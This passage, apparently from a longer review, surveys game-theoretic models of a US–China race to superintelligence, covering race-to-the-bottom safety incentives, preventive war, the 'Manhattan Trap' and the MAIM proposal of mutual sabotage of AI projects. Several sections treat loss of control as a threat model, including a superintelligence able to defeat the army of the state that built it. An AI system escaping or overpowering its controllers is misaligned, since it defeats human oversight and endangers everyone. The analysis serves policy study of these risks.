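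Contributors to the collection disagree about how to contain such fears. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger is greatest during a long period before AGI when states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety. Kreps's proposal also requires states to race openly, which is a lot to expect of governments that believe the winner will dominate the loser.

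The belief that a state must race can also be self-fulfilling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state may, by racing, persuade its rival that only racing can prevent domination, or that mutual restraint has become impossible. Some who spread this belief also profit from it. OpenAI, for instance, has argued that copyright rules would harm America's chances in an AGI race with China. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats because they stood to gain from competition.

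Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war over it but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. The worst case is policymakers who believe in the benefits of superintelligence but not its dangers. Rendall and colleagues describe the Trump administration as close to this, because it has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

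### Private gain and shared cost

Even leaders who take the danger of superintelligence seriously may have reason to race to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a game between two states, and they revise its numbers as their argument proceeds. The table gives the first three versions. Each number is the value of an outcome to one state, and only their order matters.

| Outcome for the state | As advocates of racing see it | After adding the risk of catastrophe | After also doubting the prize |
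|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Advocates of racing think a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Yet both states would prefer that neither raced, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Adding the risk of catastrophe lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, but racing remains the better choice. The incentive weakens only if racing alone brings no more than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but under their payoffs it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A state with any doubt about its rival would therefore still race, unless it could influence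 what the rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it often could, through deterrence or cooperation.

They also set aside the possibility that human extinction is much worse than a rival's victory. If the payoff when both states race were −1, a state should hold back if it is sure its rival will race. But leaders may not rank the outcomes this way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought like that might accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

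The game also leaves out every other country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises a state's chance of dominating the world by 20 percentage points and the chance that humanity loses control by 5. If the government values domination at 100 and loss of control at −300, racing brings an expected gain of 20 and an expected loss of 15, so the government races. If its rival does the same, their extra chances of domination cancel out, while the risk of losing control rises by about 10 points. Each state is then about 30 worse off than if neither had raced. Other countries face the same risk with no chance of dominating.

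Ten states racing on these terms would together add about 40 points of risk, so having fewer racers helps. But two remaining states would still have the same reason to race, because each could gain at the other's expense. A state loses that reason only when it has no rival to overtake, and even then its leaders might hurry for wealth, medical cures or power over their own citizens.

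## How a lead changes the willingness to take risks

How much a state can gain by cutting corners depends on its position relative to its rival. A state that is far ahead can slow down and still stay ahead, while one that is level may lose the race if it slows down. A state that is behind may see recklessness as its only chance. Game theorists have built several models of such races, which can't predict what a government will do but help to show which conclusions follow from which assumptions.

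### How many teams there are and what they know

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to transform the world, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

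A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and 1 and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. Suppose that each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and that no team knows anyone's skill, even its own. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, each of $n$ teams chooses a safety level of $1/n$. Slightly more safety makes a victory more valuable but less likely, and the two effects balance at that point. The risk of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

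If skills ranged only from 0 to 0.5, two teams would choose a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Each team would be more tempted to reduce safety, because a small reduction could make up for a larger share of any difference in skill.

Now suppose that all the teams know one another's skill. A leader that is ahead by $\Delta$ can be only so careful before the team behind it finds it worthwhile to overtake. Let $e$ be the enmity between them, which runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins safely, to 1, where it regards a rival's victory as a disaster. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to $s-\Delta$ to catch up, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$ to it. The laggard therefore gives up the chase when

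$$s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader avoids disaster only 20% of the time. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader avoids disaster half the time, and at 0.2 it can be completely safe. A longer lead or a less hostile rival makes the leader more careful.

In this model, adding teams raises the risk of disaster partly because it shortens the lead. With $n$ teams of random skill, the best team is ahead of the second-best by $1/(n+1)$ on average, which is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The table gives the average risk of disaster when enmity is 1.

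| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everybody knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that information increases the risk. Two teams that discover they are almost level will give up almost all their safety, whereas uncertain teams would have kept some. This result is surprising because people usually hope that transparency will calm an arms race.

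*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that race to deploy a dangerous military technology. In the model, revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart and more if they turn out to be close. The more transparent race that Sarah Kreps suggests would therefore help if the United States were well ahead of China, but could do harm if the two were level. Races in the model are also usually more dangerous the more a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory.

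### A leader and a laggard

Roussel and colleagues' game of racing or pausing makes it possible to follow both states as the gap between them grows. Their paper is a preprint that has not yet gone through peer review. They use the following quantities:

- $\Delta$ is the capability gap, which is 0 when the two states are level.
- $W$ is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1.
- $C$ is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be larger than 1.
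- $\sigma$ is uncertainty. When it is low, the more capable state almost always wins.
- $s$ is the safety level, which is the probability that the winner keeps control of what it builds. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

The last figure, a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, is Roussel and colleagues' judgement of what surveys of AI researchers imply. Between 38% and 51% of those researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control.

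If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}.$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A state that races alone gains the equivalent of $1-s$, or 0.15, in capability. A leader that races alone therefore wins as often as if its lead were $\Delta+0.15$, and a leader that pauses while the laggard races wins as often as if its lead were $\Delta-0.15$.

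State $i$, facing state $j$, chooses whichever policy gives it the higher expected utility. If $p_i$ is its chance of winning, that utility is

$$EU_i=p_i\,[s_i-(1-s_i)C]+(1-p_i)\,[s_j(1-W)-(1-s_j)C].$$

The first part covers the case in which state $i$ wins, and its own safety level determines whether it gets 1 or loses $C$. The second covers the case in which its rival wins, and state $i$ gets $1-W$ if the rival keeps control and loses $C$ if not. Only the winner's system matters in this model, so a reckless state that loses the race harms nobody.

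From this, Roussel and colleagues derive how large $C$ must be before a state prefers to pause. Let $\ell$ be the chance that the state loses when both make the same choice, and let $B=(1-s)/\sigma$. If its rival pauses, the state pauses too when

$$C\ge\frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,\ell-1.$$

If its rival races, the state still pauses when

$$C\ge\frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)\,\ell-1.$$

The probability of losing, $\ell$, is $1-P$ for the leader and $P$ for the laggard, so there are four thresholds. Because the thresholds rise with $\ell$, the state more likely to lose must fear catastrophe more before it will hold back.

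The game has one of four outcomes, depending on where $C$ falls among the thresholds. Both states may pause whatever each expects the other to do, or both may race. Each may want to pause only if it trusts the other to pause too, which is a coordination problem. Or the leader may pause while the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to take the lead.

### What a gap does to the risk

The figures in this example come from putting $s=0.85$, $W=1$ and $\sigma=0.2$ into the paper's formulas, and do not appear in the paper itself. When the two states are level, they both race if $C$ is below about 0.76, and the risk of catastrophe is then 15%. Between about 0.76 and 2.16, a mutual pause is stable as long as each state trusts the other to pause, but a mutual race is also stable. Above about 2.16, each state pauses regardless of what the other does.

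Suppose instead that the leader is ahead by 0.4, so that it would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. If the laggard races and the leader pauses, the leader still wins 78% of the time, and always safely. If the leader races too, it wins 88% of the time but keeps control in only 85% of those cases, so it wins safely only 75% of the time. The leader therefore pauses whenever $C$ is 0 or more. The laggard has more to gain from racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 22% when the leader pauses, so it pauses only if $C$ is at least about 2.10. Below that, the laggard races alone, and there is about a 3.3% chance (22% × 15%) that it wins and then loses control, causing a catastrophe.

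With a smaller lead of 0.1, the laggard accepts a mutual pause once $C$ reaches about 1.19, but the leader refuses to join a race only once $C$ reaches about 1.39. The table compares the three gaps at four values of $C$.

| Cost of losing control ($C$) | Level ($\Delta=0$) | Small lead ($\Delta=0.1$) | Large lead ($\Delta=0.4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race: 15% | Both race: 15% | Only the laggard races: 3.3% |
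| 1.0 | Both pause or both race: 0% or 15% | Both race: 15% | Only the laggard races: 3.3% |
| 1.5 | Both pause or both race: 0% or 15% | Both pause: 0% | Only the laggard races: 3.3% |
| 2.5 | Both pause: 0% | Both pause: 0% | Both pause: 0% |

When $C$ is below 0.76, a large lead lowers the risk. When $C$ is between 0.76 and 2.10, a large lead raises the risk if two evenly matched states would reliably keep an agreement to pause, but lowers it considerably if they would race instead.

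The small lead can do harm or good, depending on $C$. At $C=1$, it removes the possibility of a mutual pause, because the laggard now prefers to race and the leader's lead is too small to let the laggard race alone. At $C=1.5$, it removes the possibility of a race, because the leader will not race and the laggard, knowing this, would rather pause too.

A large lead may also make misuse more likely. Cutting the risk of losing control from 15% to 3.3% would lower the combined risk of losing control or misuse from 23.5% to 13%, provided the chance of misuse if control is kept stayed at 10%. If that chance rose to about 21%, the combined risk would stay at about 23.5%.

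### What the example depends on

The thresholds are sensitive to $\sigma$ and $W$. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 instead of 0.2, level states need a $C$ of 1.59 to sustain a mutual pause, and 8.86 before each pauses regardless of what the other does. This agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding about decisive races. Roussel and colleagues describe $\sigma$ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always wins in their contest function, so $\sigma$ is closer to a measure of luck. Lowering the winner's advantage, $W$, to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds for level states to 0.23 and 1.22.

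In this model, two states that pause still continue towards superintelligence. One of them builds it safely, and the leader is more likely to be the one that does, so a leader gives up very little by being cautious. A real moratorium would not work this way. Suppose that a pause stopped all work and left each state with something worth half a safe win, and that a state racing alone was certain to get there first. Breaking the pause would then be worth $0.85-0.15C$, which is more than 0.5 whenever $C$ is below about 2.3. The leader would break it as readily as the laggard, however large its lead. The example is therefore better evidence about whether a leader would build carefully than about whether it would stop building.

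Both states also agree on the value of $C$. If two evenly matched states disagreed, with one putting $C$ at 3 and the other at 0.5, the first would pause and the second would race. The risk would be about 10%, so the more fearful state could lower it by a third but not remove it.

The model also has only two players and one move. A real leader could pause for three months, check what its rival was doing and start again. Roussel and colleagues expect that, over time, a pause would be rational until further safety work brought less benefit than getting ahead of the opponent. They also expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. A state that lost the race might still build its own superintelligence, so the winner's care alone would not ensure safety.

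Laggards may be less reckless than the example suggests. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another study of technology races between states, finds that a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, if the two states are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, a weak laggard has little to lose by racing. The disagreement matters most for a country such as China, which is behind but capable, and whose hostility to the leader depends partly on how the leader treats it.

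### Dilemma or coordination problem

Unlike the prisoner's dilemma in the previous section, a coordination problem gives a state reason to race only if it expects its rival to race. Two states in a coordination problem would therefore keep an agreement to pause if each could see that the other was keeping it, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma both would cheat unless someone could punish them.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, argues that the race for superintelligence is a coordination problem on plausible assumptions. Each state gets 0 if nobody builds. If somebody does, there is a probability $q$ of a disaster that destroys everyone's prospects. Otherwise the winner gains as much as the loser loses. If a disaster is $k$ times as bad as winning is good, a state would rather not build alone when

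$$q>\frac{1}{1+k}.$$

If disaster is only as bad as victory is good, the risk of disaster must be above 50% for a state to do better by keeping a pause that its rival is also keeping. If disaster is nine times as bad, a risk above 10% is enough, and the essay cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both given probabilities of 10% or more. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to the other side. Fear of losing is a reason to race against a rival that is racing, but not to break a pause that the rival is keeping.

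The formula shows only when a pause could hold. To choose it, a state must also be confident enough that its rival will pause. On the essay's payoffs, the required probability is

$$r=\frac{1-q}{qk}.$$

With $k=9$ and a 20% risk of disaster, a state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will. With a 12% risk, it needs to be at least 81% sure. Near the crossover, two states in a coordination problem would need almost as much verification as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. Confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of pausing, a state can be 90% sure that a single rival will pause, but only 59% sure that all of five rivals will. This is a reason to think agreement is easier when few states can build superintelligence.

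Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, allow either kind of game. Two equally capable countries choose a normal or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them develops AGI. The first to do so gets $A$, the other gets $B$, and both pay a cost $c$ if either has accelerated. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability $x$, which is below a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

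$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c,$$

and a coordination problem when $c$ is larger. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. With $A=10$, $B=2$ and $x=0.3$, for example, it is 1.6, so a shared cost of 2 would make a mutual slow pace stable and a cost of 1 would not.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives. In the meantime they earn something from ordinary AI products. If there is a probability $p$ that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and both countries settle on a fixed policy, mutual slowness is stable when

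$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\big]<g,$$

where $g$ is how much more a country earns per round by staying slow than by accelerating alone. With the numbers above and $c=1$, $g$ must exceed 0.07 if $p$ is 90%, but 0.6 if $p$ is 50%. Cooperation gets harder as AGI appears to get closer. Countries can also sustain it by threatening to accelerate for ever if the other cheats, provided that they can detect cheating and that AGI is far enough away for the threat to matter.

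*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, is more pessimistic. It starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding repeated play, sudden "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries. Repeated play helps cooperation in one RAND model and hurts it in the other, so knowing that states interact repeatedly is little help in predicting whether they will cooperate.

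### Why a larger disaster might not deter anyone

In these models, a sufficiently terrible disaster makes a mutual pause possible. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the disaster has no effect at all on the decision to deploy. AGI is worth $V$ and costs $I$ to deploy, and it turns out aligned with probability $\pi$. Otherwise there is global ruin, which costs each player $R$. The loser receives a share $S$ of the value. Deploying first and following are then worth

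$$(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)R-I \quad\text{and}\quad S\pi V-(1-\pi)R.$$

The term for ruin is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each prefers to go first as soon as $V$ exceeds

$$V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

But deployment has a positive expected value only when $V$ exceeds

$$V_S=\frac{I+(1-\pi)R}{(1-S)\pi}.$$

Suppose that the winner takes everything, that alignment succeeds 80% of the time, and that $I=1$ and $R=100$. A rational player then deploys if AGI is worth at least 1.25, but expects a loss from deploying if it is worth less than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Making the disaster twice as bad ($R=200$) raises the upper end to 51.25 and leaves the lower end unchanged, so rational players deploy at an expected loss in more cases.

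The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on what happens if a player waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival then deploys with the same chance of alignment, so waiting neither delays deployment nor makes it safer. That may be true when two states have both finished a system and are watching each other. But if a state's nearest rival is a year away, waiting six months would postpone the danger and give the state time to reduce it.

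The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues contains the same cancellation. Once one country has accelerated, both bear $c$ in full, so the other has no reason to hold back. In the essay, too, a state has no reason to hold back against a racing rival, since disaster is equally likely whichever state builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues reach a different result because the danger in their model depends on how careful the winner is, and a state that pauses may still win. Restraint by one state then lowers the risk, and restraint by the leader lowers it most, which is why a lead matters so much in their model.

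A player's willingness to take risks also depends on how safe it thinks its rival's AGI would be. If a state thinks its own AGI would be aligned with probability 0.8 but its rival's with probability only 0.7, Tan's formulas add $0.1R$ to the value of going first. With $R=100$, that is 10, and a worse disaster now makes the state hurry more. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and it fits companies and governments that race because they think they are more responsible than their competitors. The term is negative for a laggard that believes the leader is more careful. This would give the laggard a reason to let the leader win, and a stronger one if the possible disaster were worse. A leader could therefore gain from proving to its rivals that it takes safety seriously, though it would also have to convince them that it would not dominate them afterwards.

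Tan's other remedies are to make developers liable for unsafe deployment and to share the prize. With the numbers used above and $R=100$, the suicide region disappears only if the winner hands over about 49% of the value. A government seems very unlikely to agree to that after winning, and its rival is perhaps even less likely to believe the promise beforehand.

### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for a large lead in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he calls an international safety treaty "fanciful" because each side in a tight race would be too tempted to abandon it and reach superintelligence first. He therefore wants the United States to be far enough ahead to have time for safety work. If a nearly finished superintelligence looks dangerous,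 a country two years ahead can stop for six months to make it safer, but one two months ahead probably can't.

The value of this margin depends on how fast safety research progresses. Tan assumes that the chance of misalignment after $\tau$ years of safety research is $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where $\lambda$ is the speed of learning. The Institute for Progress estimated that America leads China by six and a half months. Suppose that the chance of misalignment stands at 20% and the leader spends all of that lead on safety research. The chance falls to about 12% if $\lambda$ is 1 a year, but only to 18% if $\lambda$ is 0.2. A lead is worth having in both cases, but it can't make up for slow safety research. Extra time would also help little if researchers could learn what they need only from a more advanced system.

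A leader could also choose not to use its lead for safety. In the worked example, the leader paused because it believed that racing carried a 15% risk. Suppose its officials instead believed the risk was 1%, whichever state raced, but racing still brought the same gain in speed. If the laggard raced, a leader with a lead of 0.4 would then race too unless $C$ was above about 12. Overconfident officials therefore waste the lead without noticing. They might also prefer to use the time to get even further ahead, win a war or sell the product. The models can't show whether AI companies have used their own leads for safety, which is a question about their record.

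Officials willing to give up some of their lead by slowing down would still have to know how long it was. A government that thought its rival was a year behind, but allowed for a secret programme only two months behind, might barely slow down. A leader would also give up only part of its lead. At $C=1$ in the worked example, the leader stops being willing to pause against a racing laggard once its lead falls below about 0.15, so it could use up roughly 60% of a lead of 0.4 before it began to race. This stretches a one-move model further than it was meant to go, but it is plausible that slowing down gives a leader more reason to cut corners, because it becomes more like an equal and near-equals have the most reason to do so.

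Money could substitute for time if it let a rich leader do more safety research without slowing down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. Below a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a positive expected value, and giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer, although it arrives sooner. Above that number, AGI has a negative expected value, yet firms race anyway and extra resources make it more dangerous. Dziuda explains in an article on the paper (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win, which is the same cancellation as in Tan's argument.

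The model supports Aschenbrenner in that a few well-resourced builders are safer than many poor ones. It also gives a leader another reason to be careful. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less to keep up with. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the laggard may race because the leader has paused and left an opening. A competitor's response depends largely on whether it sees the leader's caution as relief from pressure or as an opportunity. It is more likely to see an opportunity if it expects the winner to take everything.

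A state also has to gain a large lead before it can use it, and it can usually do that only by racing. On the way from parity to a lead of 0.4, it passes through a lead of 0.1, where at $C=1$ both sides race and the risk is highest. The laggard can anticipate that the lead will grow and may act before the gap becomes too large to close.

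## How rivals respond to a state that pulls ahead

In most of the models above, a state that falls behind can only race or pause. A real government can also attack the leading state's data centres, steal its models or bargain for limits on both sides. A leading state that expects any of this may hide its project or hurry to finish it.

### Why an expected decline can cause war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland traces major wars to great powers that expected a steep and lasting decline. On his account, Germany went to war in 1914 largely because its leaders thought Russia would soon be too strong to beat.

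James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why the two sides might fail to reach a settlement. War destroys things both want, so some peaceful division would leave both better off than fighting. But a rising state can't credibly promise how it will act once it is stronger.

In a simplified version of his argument, two states dispute something worth 1 in total, and a share $\delta$ of that value lies in the future, after the balance of power has shifted. The declining state would win a war today with probability $p_1$ and a later one with probability $p_2$, and fighting costs it $c$. The most the rising state can hand over today is $1-\delta$. After that, the declining state can expect only what its reduced strength will get it. It therefore fights now if

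$$p_1-c>(1-\delta)+\delta p_2.$$

Suppose the laggard's chance of winning a war is $p_1=0.5$ now and $p_2=0.05$ later, with a discount factor of $\delta=0.9$ and a war cost of $c=0.2$. War now is worth 0.3 to the laggard, while waiting is worth only 0.145, even if the rival gives up everything at stake today. If $p_2$ were 0.4, waiting would be worth 0.46 and the laggard would keep the peace. A lead is therefore much less provocative if it leaves the laggard with a reasonable chance later than if it would leave the laggard helpless. People who think superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage expect it to leave laggards helpless.

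Fearon also argued that states fight when each overestimates its own chances. Rendall and colleagues think AI could make this more common, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyber attack had already compromised its forces.

### Nuclear rivals and Taiwan

Nuclear weapons make fighting far more destructive. In the first example, waiting becomes the better choice once $c$ exceeds 0.355, and $c$ would be far higher than that in a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues, citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think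 a government might take such a risk again, especially if it could see that the other side's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

A state that has fallen behind would probably try something short of all-out war first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that it might use cyber attacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping that the conflict would stay limited. Suppose that a strike would halve the chance that the rival comes to dominate it, and that its government considers nuclear war five times as bad as domination. If the government puts the chance of domination at 10%, it should accept no more than about a 1% risk that the strike leads to nuclear war. The acceptable risk rises to about 5% if the chance of domination is 50%, and to about 10% if it is 90%. A government that is nearly certain it will be dominated may therefore take risks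 that a less pessimistic government would reject.

The lagging state could also try to make its nuclear deterrent harder to disable. Rendall and colleagues warn that weaker states might automate decisions to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Automation would protect against a surprise attack but make a false alarm more dangerous.

If the United States pulls ahead, China could slow it without attacking American territory by cutting off the supply of Taiwanese chips, which American companies depend on. China has less to lose from doing this because American export rules cut it off from the best chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. If the two countries were already fighting there, attacks on American data centres would seem less extreme.

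### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman examine the case for racing to build it by granting two of its assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to be true, progress must be too fast for rivals to keep up, and the system must be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The second is that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions.

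A rival that shares these beliefs will see the project as a threat to its existence and may attack it. The project could avoid an attack if the rival did not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no need to race against it. The project could also avoid one by staying secret, but that is unlikely for something that needs so much electricity and so many buildings, chips and researchers. Or the rival might choose not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. A rival that can steal the research by spying will keep up, and one that can't has more reason to attack.

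The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat the army of the state that built it. The fast progress that would give the system this advantage would also leave its builders little time to develop new control methods when the old ones stopped working.

Even if the state won and kept control of the system, the few people directing it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become far more likely, and that a hurried, secret project would leave no time for legislatures or the public to set limits. The United States could defeat an authoritarian rival but lose its own democracy. They conclude that the race is self-defeating, because the assumptions that make it seem necessary also imply that it is dangerous.

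The argument is convincing about the dangers, although conditions that favor the first may make the second less likely. A jump sudden enough to bring a decisive advantage might be over before a rival could attack, while slower progress would give rivals time to attack but also to catch up. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of this debate, Delaney thinks that an intelligence explosion lasting months to years would probably allow both.

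"Self-defeating" is a stronger claim than "dangerous", and one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples counts against it. In that example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. A rational United States would therefore build, unless it were more than 90% sure that China would also hold back.

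The other two dangers add to the risk of racing. A 10% chance of a ruinous war would bring the total to 19%, still just below 20%. A further 10% chance that the winners would end American democracy would raise it to about 27%, and holding back would then be better. But this last danger mostly falls on citizens. Leaders who expect to direct the superintelligence might not count it as a loss, so they could still rationally race when their citizens would want them to stop. An autocratic government has no democracy to lose, though its leaders might fear a coup by whoever ran the project. Racing is therefore most attractive where a few people already make the decision and expect to stay in charge, so the trap deters a state less when power inside it is concentrated.

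### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect states to resist a rival's attempt to dominate them with AI, but they want to turn this resistance into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state leaves its AI projects open to sabotage by the other, so neither can expect to finish a superintelligence alone. The process would run roughly as follows:

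1. Each state spies on the other's leading AI projects.
2. It makes known what it will not tolerate. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people.
3. If the rival goes ahead, it sabotages the project covertly, for instance by interfering with a training run.
4. If that fails, it launches open cyber attacks.
5. It then attacks data centres or their power supply physically.
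6. As a last resort, it threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The rival can back down at any step. It may also agree to inspections, because a state that can see what the other is doing has less reason to attack out of fear.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a rival's AI project before it becomes dangerous, rather than threatening to retaliate after an attack. The threat can therefore work even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage. They also think present projects are easy targets, because the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily put underground, most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

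Several critics doubt that a state could tell when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that AI capabilities improve broadly and often unpredictably. A model trained to write better software may also be better at AI research, and developers can extend its abilities after training. A state could approach a recursion in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Abecassis also argues that the proposal is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to threaten sabotage but is supposed to obtain them by threatening sabotage.

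Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. The United States has never specified how bad a cyber attack must be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. This is a good reply to the demand for precise red lines, but it doesn't solve the problem of monitoring, because an attack on the power grid is obvious when it happens and the start of a recursion might not be.

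Sabotage also might not do enough damage. Developers can restart from a saved copy of a model. Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotage each other's projects, and both projects continue, but more slowly.

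Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, analysts at RAND, make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme, which is about all it would lose if the sabotage succeeded. It may as well try. If success is worth $V$ and an attempt costs $K$, the threat of losing the project deters an attempt only if the chance of successful sabotage is above

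$$1-\frac{K}{V}.$$

If the prize is worth 20 times the cost of pursuing it, sabotage must work more than 95% of the time to deter a state from trying. If sabotage is less reliable than that, the state's rival would also have to threaten further punishment, which Abecassis thinks would make the proposal much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of attack can help even when it does not stop the project. A state that goes ahead anyway must spend money protecting its data centres, and it may choose safer methods than a recursion if a recursion would provoke an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise think that deterrence could slow AI but not halt it permanently. They see this as an advantage over racing, because mutual deterrence slows both sides.

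Slowing only the leader could be worse than doing nothing. If Chinese sabotage delayed American developers by six months while Chinese developers kept working, it would erase nearly all of the estimated American lead. In most of the models in the previous section, rivals have the strongest incentive to cut corners when they are nearly equal. Sabotage lowers the risk from a race only if each side sabotages the other or if it persuades both to stop.

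The laggard's threat may also fail because the leader can make threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the US nuclear strategy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also harden its data centres and commit in advance to massive retaliation. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if cyber attacks and covert sabotage no longer worked, the laggard could threaten only missile strikes, which would make the situation very unstable.

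Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and worry that poor intelligence would lead states to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that any race to superintelligence would risk premature attacks. The second point is probably right, but a public doctrine of sabotage could also make such attacks seem more normal, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect diplomatic norms to move that way.

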